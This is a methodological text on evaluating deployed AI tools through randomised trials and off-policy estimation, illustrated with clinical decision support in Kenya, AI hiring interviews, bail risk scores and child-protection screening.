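Here m is the number of cases per worker and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of cases that share a worker. The planners of a later AI Consult trial assumed 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Even this small correlation raises the requirement from 10,800 to 16,200 patients per group, or 180 clinicians per group. Adding patients can't make up for having too few clinicians. With 50 clinicians per group and the same correlation, no number of visits would provide more information than about 8,900 independent visits, short of the 10,800 needed.

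### Blinding, assignment and stopping

Staff know when they are using an AI system, but the people who judge the outcomes usually don't need to know. In the later AI Consult trial, neither the patients nor the research assistants who phoned them knew which group the patients were in, and the physicians who classified the outcomes saw summaries that left this out. In *Better Together*, the managers who held the final job interviews didn't know which candidates recruiters had picked with the AI's help.

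The analysis should count every case in the group to which the lottery assigned it, whatever happened next. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. In the AI interview experiment, 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems. Jabarian and Henkel kept these applicants in the AI group. If they had dropped them, they would have compared everyone assigned to a human with only the applicants who were willing to talk to the AI and had no technical problems.

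The deployer also has to decide in advance when the study will end. An analyst who tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points, each time at the usual 5% level, has about a 14% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. Any early tests should therefore use a stricter threshold. The deployer can reasonably require less evidence to stop because of harm than to stop because the AI seems to help. In the AI Consult trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the study. The trial had no formal rule for stopping early if the tool appeared effective.

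A dated public plan lets an auditor check that these choices came before the results. The plan for *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) is dated 7 March 2025, the day the first applications in the sample arrived.

### The AI Consult trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, improved patients' health. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. From April to July 2025, 52 officers worked with AI Consult and 51 worked without it.

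The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failure was rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the failure rates. The adjusted estimate therefore suggests about 23% fewer failures with the tool, while the raw figures show slightly more, but either difference could be due to chance.

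The reversal most likely happened because the two groups' patients were split differently between the two clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, officers without the tool saw 585 patients and officers with it saw 90. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. A lottery balances the groups on average, but with about six officers per clinic, a single draw can be far from balanced. The invented figures below show how this could produce a similar result.

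| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| High-risk | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both | 110 of 5,000 (2.20%) | 112 of 5,000 (2.24%) |

In each clinic the tool cuts failures by a fifth, yet the totals are almost equal, because most of the patients in the tool group went to the high-risk clinic. Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model largely corrects for this by comparing officers within the same clinic. It also limits the influence of any single officer with many patients and an unusually high failure rate.

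The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one, provided the researchers chose the adjustment before they saw the results. An auditor can check this in their public analysis plan. The model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which weakens the support from its finding that estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. A lottery within each clinic would have avoided most of the problem. Penda used one in its 2025 rollout, and adjustment changed the estimated fall in diagnostic errors only from 16.0% to 16.8%.

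### Patients who saw both groups

Some patients see more than one clinician, for instance when a shift ends. In the trial, 306 consultations involved officers from both groups. According to the methods section, the intention-to-treat analysis kept these consultations, but the patient numbers in the main analysis add up only if the researchers left them out. The researchers also left out 254 patients who saw several officers from the same group, even though those patients' group was clear.

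These 560 patients could affect the result because there were only 196 treatment failures among the 9,347 patients analyzed. If treatment failed for 5% of the excluded patients, they would have added 28 more. A visit that needs a second officer may well be more complicated than most, and the tool could affect how often that happens, for example by making visits longer. The trial's per-protocol analysis, which is meant to cover only cases that followed the plan, also gave 0.77. But it doesn't show whether the exclusions affected the result, because it differed from the main analysis by only 33 patients and one failure.

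Korom and colleagues likewise excluded 1,166 mixed visits. It is safer to count each patient under the first clinician who saw them, which slightly weakens the contrast between the groups but preserves the random assignment.

Contamination may also have begun before the trial, which started on 22 April 2025, four days after the end of a rollout that had given AI Consult to half of Penda's clinicians. Unless the trial's random assignment kept the earlier groups together, many officers in the comparison group had been using the tool until the week before. The trial would then partly compare officers who had the tool with officers who had learned from it before losing access.

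### What the null result rules out

The result of this trial isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the tool made no difference. The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. A large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, as is a reduction of more than 13 per 1,000, but a modest reduction remains quite possible.

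The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. It had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, by the formula above and with the planners' assumed design effect of 1.5. That fall would have spared one patient in every 200 a treatment failure, at a cost of about four US cents per patient for running the model.

A null result does not show that a system is safe. To show safety, a deployer should first state the largest increase in harm it would accept, say two extra failures per 1,000, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. The AI Consult results would have passed that test for treatment failure, but Agweyu and colleagues had not set such a margin. They call the tool safe in their summary but are more careful in their discussion, where they warn that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.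 Only 31 patients died or were admitted to hospital, and according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting modest effects on such rare outcomes could require a sample of more than 100,000.

The result also may not hold for other clinics or newer models. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, so it had less room to improve than many clinics do. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o.

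### Better notes without better outcomes

The same trial found clear improvements in the clinicians' records. A panel of physicians rated 2,000 consultations without knowing which officers had used the tool. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes.

The 2025 study had similar results. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics (the figures for the two groups add up to 39,579). Physicians who rated a random sample of 5,666 visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. Penda phoned patients eight days later, but only about 38% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with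 4.3% in the other group, but chance could easily produce that difference.

Ratings of notes and diagnoses are process measures, which assess how staff did the work. They are attractive because errors are common enough that a study can detect a change with relatively few cases. Detecting a fall in diagnostic errors as large as the one in the 2025 study takes only about 1,100 rated visits per group. Detecting the half-point difference in how patients felt would take about 24,000 patients per group, and the study had fewer than 8,000 answers per group.

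A process measure can improve without benefiting the patient. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write down missing details, and the raters judged the visits from what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group had a median length of about 600 characters, against 490 in the other group. Errors in history-taking fell by 32%, twice as much as errors in diagnosis. This would be expected if part of the gain came from clinicians recording questions they were already asking. The physicians rating the visits knew nothing about the tool, but that didn't enable them to distinguish better care from better notes.

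Physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while GPT-4.1, used as a rater, found 22% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians whose notes a language model checks may learn to write notes that language models rate highly. A deployer that uses one model to grade work done with the help of another should expect a similar bias.

The 2025 estimate of 16% also combines the effect of the software with that of a campaign to encourage its use. During the main study period, Penda coached the clinicians who had the tool, appointed colleagues to promote it, and showed each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The comparison group got none of this. In the first month, before the campaign began, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, and the true difference could have been zero. The combined effect is the right measure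 for a clinic that plans to use both the tool and the campaign. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool.

Improvements in care may still not show up in outcomes. Trial co-author Alastair Denniston notes in the University of Birmingham article that many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover anyway. Officers also fully followed the tool's advice in only about a fifth of the 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed.

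Outcome measures can mislead too. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Perhaps patients who wanted an antibiotic and got one left satisfied. If so, a tool that stopped needless prescriptions could look harmful on any measure that counts a visit to another clinic as a failure.

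A deployer should make a final outcome the main measure and use process measures to explain it. When a study is too small to detect any plausible change in outcomes, it can show at most that the AI improved the work as raters judged it. In medicine, that result may justify a larger trial, but it doesn't show how many patients were better off.

### Applicants whom the AI interview turned away

In hiring, even the final outcomes may be measured only for the applicants who were hired. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm in the Philippines that fills entry-level customer service jobs. The firm chose to send about 60% of eligible applicants to the AI and 20% to human interviewers, and to let the other 20% choose between the two. Of the 40,103 applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of the 13,557 assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%.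 Applicants assigned to the AI were also more likely to be in the job a month after starting it (5.42% against 4.62%), and Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

Recruiters knew whether the AI or a person had conducted each interview, and they gave higher scores to the applicants the AI had interviewed, so leniency could explain part of the increase in offers. But lenient recruiters would presumably have hired weaker workers, and among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were slightly more likely to start the job and to stay in it.

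About 90% of the applicants in the AI group received no offer. The experiment shows that the AI did not lower applicants' chances on average, but not how many individuals lost an offer because of it. Under the limits given earlier for the fraction harmed, between 0% and 8.7% of applicants would have received an offer after a human interview but not after an AI one. That is at most about 3,500 of the 40,103 applicants assigned to the AI. Applicants who refused to talk to the AI, or whose call failed, could easily be among them. Comparing offer rates between the AI and human interviews within groups that the firm could identify beforehand, such as older applicants or those with weaker English, would narrow the range if the AI lowered the chances of some of these groups.

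In this experiment, giving one applicant an offer did not have to mean denying one to another, because recruiters made an offer to anyone above a quality threshold and the firm's clients steadily needed workers. If the number of vacancies were fixed, like the grant fund in the tenants example, the extra offers in the AI group would partly be taken from the human group, and the difference in offers between the groups would overstate the benefit to applicants.

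The second experiment in *Better Together* has a related problem. The platform assigned 25,536 applicants to the process with an AI interview and 8,957 to the usual one, and recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. An applicant's chance of becoming a finalist therefore depended on the size of the group, so the experiment can't show whether the AI interview helped or hurt applicants in general. The larger group also gave recruiters more people to choose from. In one of the paper's simulations, this alone raised the finalists' pass rate by 4.5 percentage points, out of a measured difference of 20. When people compete for a fixed number of places, the two groups should be the same size, or the places should be in proportion to group size.

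To learn whether an AI interview leaves rejected people worse off, a researcher would have to follow everyone in both groups and compare how many have a job, at any employer, some months later. The hiring studies come close but don't make this comparison. Five months after the *Better Together* experiment, 21% of applicants who had failed the AI interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had never completed it. Both figures come from the AI group, so they reflect how keenly people were looking for work more than any effect of the interview.

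Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, looked up applicants' careers a year after they applied for technology jobs in the United States. Scores from a commercial AI tool were at least twice as accurate as recruiters' scores at predicting who was doing well. This suggests the AI was better at ranking candidates, but the comparison doesn't measure how a low AI ranking affected the people who received one.

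### The ethics of withholding and imposing

Withholding a system is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps. The AI Consult trial supports the case for holdouts because clinicians were enthusiastic about the tool, yet its effect on patients is still uncertain. Withholding is also easier to defend when the deployer can't give the system to everyone at once, because a lottery is then a fair way to decide who gets it first.

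Shadow mode makes withholding harder to defend in individual cases, because the software has already produced a warning that nobody sees. During the 2025 rollout, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group. The hidden system had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant in the group with the tool died after red alerts recommended oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Two deaths are too few to show which group was safer, but a deployer that logs hidden warnings should decide beforehand which ones are serious enough to show to staff in both groups. If cases are analysed by original assignment, the comparison would then measure the effect of the remaining warnings.

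Assigning people to an AI can also harm them. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different kinds of interview or to none. Requiring applicants to record their answers on a platform, with no interviewer present, cut the share who continued with their application by 53%, while a live online interview cut it by 20%. Women were more likely than men to drop out of the recorded format. Applicants in such an experiment can lose a real job opportunity, so the experiment needs the same safeguards as one that withholds something useful.

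Consent procedures vary. Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from patients and clinical officers, and had to exclude 570 patients whose officers had not agreed to take part. For the 2025 study, an ethics committee accepted Penda's general consent form, because patients received the care they would have had during the rollout anyway.

Letting people opt out of the AI respects their wishes, and analysts can account for it by counting them in the group they were originally assigned to. Comparing people who chose the AI with people who chose a human would reintroduce confounding. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, 78% of the applicants who were allowed to choose picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than the rest. Offering a choice can also hurt applicants. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in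 which employers treat an applicant's choice of interviewer as a sign of ability. As a result, weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. A deployer that offers an opt-out should therefore hide the choice from whoever makes the decision.

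## Trials in which a person makes the final decision

Many AI systems only advise, and a person makes the decision. A trial of such a system randomises who sees the advice, and those who see it remain free to ignore it. Randomising the decisions, for instance by jailing or releasing defendants by lot, would measure the effects of jail rather than the usefulness of the advice. Randomising the advice is often possible even where the law requires a human decision, but the effects are usually small because the advice leaves most decisions unchanged.

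Suppose a risk score changes a judge's decision in 6% of cases, and one in five of those changes prevents an offence. The offence rate then falls by 1.2 percentage points. If the rate started at 25%, detecting that fall would take about 20,000 cases per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. A fall in offences would not prove that the advice was good, since a judge who jailed everyone would also prevent offences.

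### Person alone, person with AI, AI alone

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compare a person deciding alone, a person who sees the AI's recommendation, and an AI whose recommendation takes effect automatically. They apply their method to the first court hearing after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge can require cash bail or accept a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court that needs no deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a hearing, committing a new offence and committing a new violent offence. A fixed formula combines the scores with other considerations and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

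The method starts from a default decision, here the signature bond, and classifies every decision by what the defendant would do under that default.

| | Judge accepts a signature bond | Judge requires cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend on a signature bond | Missed offence | Correct |
| Would not offend on a signature bond | Correct | Unnecessary bail |

The misclassification rate is the share of cases in the two error cells. If one error is worse than the other, the evaluator can set a cost c for unnecessary bail, relative to a cost of 1 for a missed offence:

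expected loss = share of missed offences + c × share of unnecessary bail

When c is 1, the expected loss equals the misclassification rate.

When a judge requires bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Because of this problem, called selective labels, we can't count the unnecessary bail decisions in either group, but a trial can still measure how much the rate of unnecessary bail differs between the groups. Apart from chance differences, the lottery gives both groups the same share of defendants who would not offend on a signature bond. Each of these defendants either gets a signature bond and commits no offence, which the court can observe, or gets unnecessary bail. So if the share of defendants who get a signature bond and commit no offence is two percentage points higher when the judge sees the recommendation, the share who get unnecessary bail must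 be two points lower.

This argument assumes that the recommendation affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. That is plausible when defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, but less so for a tool like AI Consult, which can also change what a clinician asks and explains. The argument also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in others.

### What the recommendation did for the judge

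In the Dane County trial, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge the recommendation if the number was even. The interim data cover 1,891 defendants, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The counts below come from the first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020).

| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with recommendation (948 cases) |
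|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the recommendation, the share of missed offences was 1.07 percentage points lower. The share of defendants who got a signature bond and did not offend was 0.67 points higher, so unnecessary bail was lower by the same amount. Together these reduce the misclassification rate by 1.74 points, but chance could easily explain that reduction, since the 95% confidence interval on these raw counts runs from about 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more.

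Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used updated outcomes and adjusted for defendants' recorded traits, also found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes, overall or by race or sex. They call their estimates relatively precise, but an interval anywhere near as wide as the raw one would include both a worthwhile improvement and a serious deterioration. The judge's decisions also changed little, matching the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had.

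### What the tool would have done alone

The tool never decided a case by itself, but its recommendation is on record for every defendant. When the judge and the tool agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements matter for comparing them. In 195 of the 943 cases that the judge decided alone, the tool recommended bail and the judge accepted a signature bond, and the court knows what those defendants did. In another 89, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge required bail, so the outcome under the tool's choice is unknown.

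Suppose that 78 of the 195 committed a new offence. The judge missed those 78 offences, and the tool would have imposed unnecessary bail on the other 117 defendants, which is 39 more errors than the judge made. On the 89 unknown cases, the tool could have made anywhere from 89 fewer errors than the judge to 89 more. In total, the tool would have made between 50 fewer errors and 128 more, so we can't say whether the judge or the tool is more accurate.

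We can still say whether the tool or the judge imposes more unnecessary bail. The tool would have done so 117 times in the first set of disagreements, and the judge at most 89 times in the second. The trial can therefore bound the difference between the AI and the person, and sometimes the bounds show which of them does worse. Data from the other group narrow the bounds further, because the judge was less likely to require bail against the tool's recommendation after seeing it (7.4% of cases, down from 9.4%).

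Using the real outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, with no clear difference in missed offences. For violent offences, the judge did better if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed offence; for missed hearings, the threshold was 1.63. Below those thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and no ratio between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the tool.

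The analysis of violent offences counts bail as unnecessary for anyone who would not commit one, including a defendant who would have skipped court or burgled a house. Only about 5% of defendants committed a violent offence, so almost any use of bail looks harsh by this standard. The judge also had a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family, so the comparison doesn't show whether the judge or the AI system makes better use of the same information.

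An evaluator can apply the same method to a model that wasn't used in the trial, as long as the model can run on the stored cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and bail. Llama 3 also would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. It is far behind current models, but a court could test a newer one on the same data without another trial.

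### Safe, preventable and risky defendants

Imai and colleagues divide defendants by what they would do under each decision, because classifying decisions by the default outcome does not show whether bail would have prevented the offence. Safe defendants would not offend either way, preventable ones would offend only without bail, and risky ones would offend regardless. Good advice should lead to more bail for preventable defendants and less for safe ones.

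If bail never makes anyone more likely to offend, the lottery is enough to estimate the direction of each effect. Estimating its size requires a much stronger assumption, that the data record everything that influences both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. This is doubtful because the judge knows things about defendants' jobs and families that the data may not record. Imai and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that a hidden factor, of varying strength, influenced both. The results mostly held, although those for women became very uncertain.

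An estimated 67% of defendants would attend their hearings on a signature bond, 20% would miss one even with a large bail, and the other 13% would attend only if bail were set. Overall, the recommendation had little effect on how the judge treated any of these groups. There were signs that it led to more signature bonds for women regardless of their risk, which made decisions more lenient but no better at separating high-risk from low-risk cases. It may also have led to harsher decisions for men at risk of violent offending, so the gap between the sexes seemed to widen. The gap between white and non-white men did not detectably change. All the subgroup results are fragile, because the data include only 400 women and 109 defendants who committed a violent offence.

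### Advice that spoils a right answer

Advice that improves decisions on average can still mislead people who would have been right without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, say that a tool causes harm when an expert who would have answered correctly alone answers wrongly with it. This definition applies the comparative account of harm to the expert's answer, so it has the familiar problem that we see only one of the two answers.

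Some experiments seem to avoid the problem by asking people to answer first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, examined data from an earlier experiment of this kind, in which people predicted whether defendants would violate their release terms. The person's first answer was better than the algorithm's in 36% of predictions. Seeing the advice made 32% of those answers worse, or about 12% of all predictions.

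However, the first answer may differ from what the person would have said if the tool did not exist. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who always saw the algorithm's advice after their first answer matched or beat its accuracy on 58% of first answers, compared with 52% for people who never saw the advice. Seeing the advice probably taught people to predict better, and comparing first and revised answers would miss that benefit.

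One way to limit the damage is to show advice only when it is likely to help. Noti and Chen trained a model to identify those cases from the person's first answer and the details of the case. They tested it on 1,096 online participants, who each assessed 50 defendants. On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.781 with selective advice, 0.770 when they always saw the advice and 0.719 without any. Compared with constant advice, selective advice cut false alarms from 38% to 23% but raised the share of actual violations that participants missed from 42% to 51%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

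Straitouri and colleagues study a tool that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers, from which the expert must choose. They set a limit on the tool's harm before anyone uses it. They assume that shortening the list never turns a right answer into a wrong one if the right answer is still on the list. Under this assumption, the tool causes harm exactly when the expert would have been right alone and the shortlist leaves out the right answer. A deployer can count such cases by collecting experts' unaided answers and running the tool on the same questions.

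Suppose there are n questions, and in k of them the expert was right and the shortlist omitted the right answer. The deployer chooses how long the shortlists should be so that:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit on harm

With 999 questions and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9. The guarantee holds on average if new cases and experts resemble those in the sample.

Straitouri and colleagues tested this on blurred photographs that people had to sort into 16 categories. One dataset contains 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people, and another has 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used the shortlists. The method usually kept estimated harm below the limit, but every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm. A 1% limit ruled out the most accurate setting, so the deployer would have to accept more errors overall to mislead fewer people who would have been right unaided.

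The main experiments estimate harm using the same assumption as the method, so they don't test that assumption. A weaker version, which an experiment can check, is that shorter lists containing the right answer don't lower people's success rate. This version gives a range for the harm, but Straitouri and colleagues found that the range was often wide.

### Learning, trust and carry-over

A worker's hundredth case with an AI tool may go differently from the first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate the help a tool gives now from the changes that past use has produced. The invented figures below are for workers on their hundredth case.

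| First 99 cases | Hundredth case | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | Without the tool | 80% |
| Without the tool | With the tool | 86% |
| With the tool | With the tool | 83% |
| With the tool | Without the tool | 76% |

The global effect is the difference between always having the tool and never having it, here +3 points. It is the sum of an immediate effect of +6, from using the tool for the first time, and a habituation effect of −3, from having used it before. The skilling effect is −4, because workers who lose the tool do worse than those who never had it.

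A trial that randomises each case separately measures none of these. If every worker has the tool for a random half of cases, and half the exposure produces half the change, workers get 84.5% of aided cases right and 78% of unaided ones. The trial would show a benefit of 6.5 points, more than double the true global effect, because workers are less complacent on aided cases than they would be with constant use, and exposure to the tool has already made their unaided decisions worse.

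The bias can also run the other way. Suppose workers follow a tool more readily as they get used to it, and let b be the eventual rise in how often they agree with it. The tool is right with probability a, so for a yes-or-no decision the extra agreement raises accuracy by b(2a − 1). If the trial provides the tool in a share p of cases, Wang and Baiocchi show that over a long trial it underestimates the global effect by:

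(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

For a tool that is right 80% of the time, with p = 0.5 and b = 0.2, that is six points. If workers instead tire of false alarms and start to ignore the tool, the trial overestimates the benefit. Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review dealt with such changes in behaviour.

They recommend a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns workers to always have the tool, never have it, or start or stop using it at staggered dates. On any date, comparing new users with people who have never had the tool gives its immediate effect. Comparing long-standing users with new ones gives habituation, and comparing people who have just lost the tool with those who never had it gives the skilling effect.

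The drawback is that each comparison uses only some of the workers. In one set of simulations, the design needed at least 175 workers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when habits changed strongly, and more than 3,600 when they changed weakly. Few deployers have that many. If the global effect is all that matters, it is simpler to give each worker the tool for the whole trial or not at all. A deployer worried about lost skills could then withdraw the tool from a few randomly chosen users at the end.

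Both designs assume that workers don't influence each other and that the tool stays the same. A language model that writes free text and adapts to its user breaks the second assumption, and Wang and Baiocchi leave that problem to later work.

The Dane County trial randomised individual cases, and a single judge decided both the odd and the even ones, so the comparison group may have been contaminated. Imai and colleagues tested for influence between cases and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have lacked the power to detect it.

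### Choosing which children to visit

A trial in child protection found clearer benefits for the people affected by the decisions. Grimon and Mills (2026) report it in *Better Together?*, which is unrelated to the hiring study of the same name. In a large Colorado county, teams of social workers review reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal to foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. The researchers randomised households, and teams could see the scores only for families in the treatment group. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

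Injury-related hospitalisations were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, and a broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. The share of families investigated did not change, so the gain came from choosing different families to investigate. Hospital records exist for every child, investigated or not, so this trial avoids the missing outcomes of the bail trial.

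The hospital estimates use only the 3,431 children referred in the first year, because workers could see everyone's scores once the trial ended. The researchers did not include this restriction in their original plan, but they disclose the change and report that the main results also hold in the full sample.

Teams considered more than the score when choosing which children to investigate. The algorithm did not use the new allegation, which the workers had just heard, and their notes suggest that the score helped them consider the allegation in light of the family's history. The trial had no group in which the algorithm alone made the decisions, because that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills therefore estimate bounds on how well the algorithm would have done alone, and conclude that workers with the score probably did better.

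The same pool of about 170 workers took part in the meetings for both groups of families, so contamination between the groups could have made the trial understate the tool's effect. But if workers came to rely on the scores, their decisions without scores may have got worse, which would make the trial overstate the effect.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a risk score, foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of that fall could come from the move to foster care itself, because the child no longer lives with the family that people were reporting. The Colorado hospital records are stronger evidence that children were safer.

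## Estimating an untried policy from decision logs

A trial measures only the policies it puts into practice, but deployers often want to know about an untried one, such as a higher threshold or a new model. If the existing system makes some of its choices at random, its logs may be enough to evaluate the new policy. Off-policy evaluation uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how another would have performed, and a single log can be used to evaluate many candidate policies. It is simplest for one-step decisions, in which the deployer takes one action per case and later observes an outcome.

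### Four estimates from eight requests

Suppose the refund company assigns requests by lottery, with the same propensities as before, and customers rate the result from 1 to 5. The company wants to know what the average rating would be if the AI handled every request.

| Request | Handled by | Propensity | Weight | Rating | Predicted rating with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | AI | 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 |
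| Easy | AI | 0.8 | 1.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Easy | AI | 0.8 | 1.25 | 3 | 4 |
| Easy | Staff | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard | AI | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Hard | AI | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Hard | Staff | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Hard | Staff | 0.8 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

The importance weight w is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by that action's propensity. The new policy always uses the AI, so an easy request that the AI handled has weight 1/0.8 = 1.25, and every case that staff handled has weight 0. The last column comes from a model fitted to last year's records. In the formulas, n is the number of cases, y is the outcome, π(a|x) is the new policy's probability of taking action a given inputs x, and m(x, a) is the model's prediction.

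The direct method ignores the recorded ratings and averages the model's predictions for what the new policy would do:

direct method = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a)

Here that is (4 × 4 + 4 × 2.5)/8 = 3.25.

Inverse propensity weighting uses the recorded outcomes and no model. A hard request had a one-in-five chance of reaching the AI, so each one that did counts five times, for itself and for four like it that probably went to staff:

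inverse propensity weighting = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ

The weighted ratings add up to 1.25 × 12 + 5 × 6 = 45, and 45/8 is about 5.6, which is impossible on a five-point scale. By chance, the lottery sent two of the four hard requests to the AI, compared with an average of 0.8, so the weights add up to 13.75 instead of 8.

The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights:

self-normalised estimate = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

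This gives 45/13.75 = 3.3. The result is a weighted average of real ratings, so it can never leave the scale.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the recorded outcomes to correct the model's errors:

doubly robust estimate = direct method + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ))

For the easy requests, the errors are +1, 0 and −1, which cancel. For the hard ones, they are +1.5 and −0.5, so the correction is 5 × 1/8 = 0.625 and the estimate is 3.9. With so few cases, none of the four figures is very reliable. Averaging the AI's ratings within each type of request, and then across the two types, would give 3.5.

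### When each estimator fails

The direct method is stable, but it is biased if the model is wrong about the cases that matter to the new policy. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) that analysts usually fit the model without knowing which policy they will evaluate. The model may then be most accurate for actions the new policy rarely takes.

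Inverse propensity weighting is unbiased if the propensities are correct and there is overlap. However, its estimates can be unstable, because an action with a propensity of 0.01 can have a weight of 100. The self-normalised form gives steadier estimates but introduces a small bias.

The doubly robust estimator is right on average if either the model or the propensities are correct. If the model is correct, its errors average zero whatever the weights. If the propensities are correct, the weighted errors average out to the model's mean error under the new policy, and the correction removes it. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased.

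*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) compares these methods on rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as the customers most likely to respond to an offer. Where the true answer was known, the typical error was about 3% for both the direct method and the doubly robust estimator, 4.2% for the self-normalised form and 5.7% for plain weighting. On a dataset with a nonlinear pattern, using a cruder outcome model raised the direct method's error from 3.6% to 9.9%, but the doubly robust estimator's only from 3.7% to 4.9%.

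Plain weighting became much less accurate when Li replaced the true propensities with estimates. The share of test settings in which it was off by more than 10% rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, while the doubly robust results barely changed. Li's simulated assignment rule was unusually hard to recover from data, so these figures are close to a worst case, but they are a good reason to record propensities instead of reconstructing them later.

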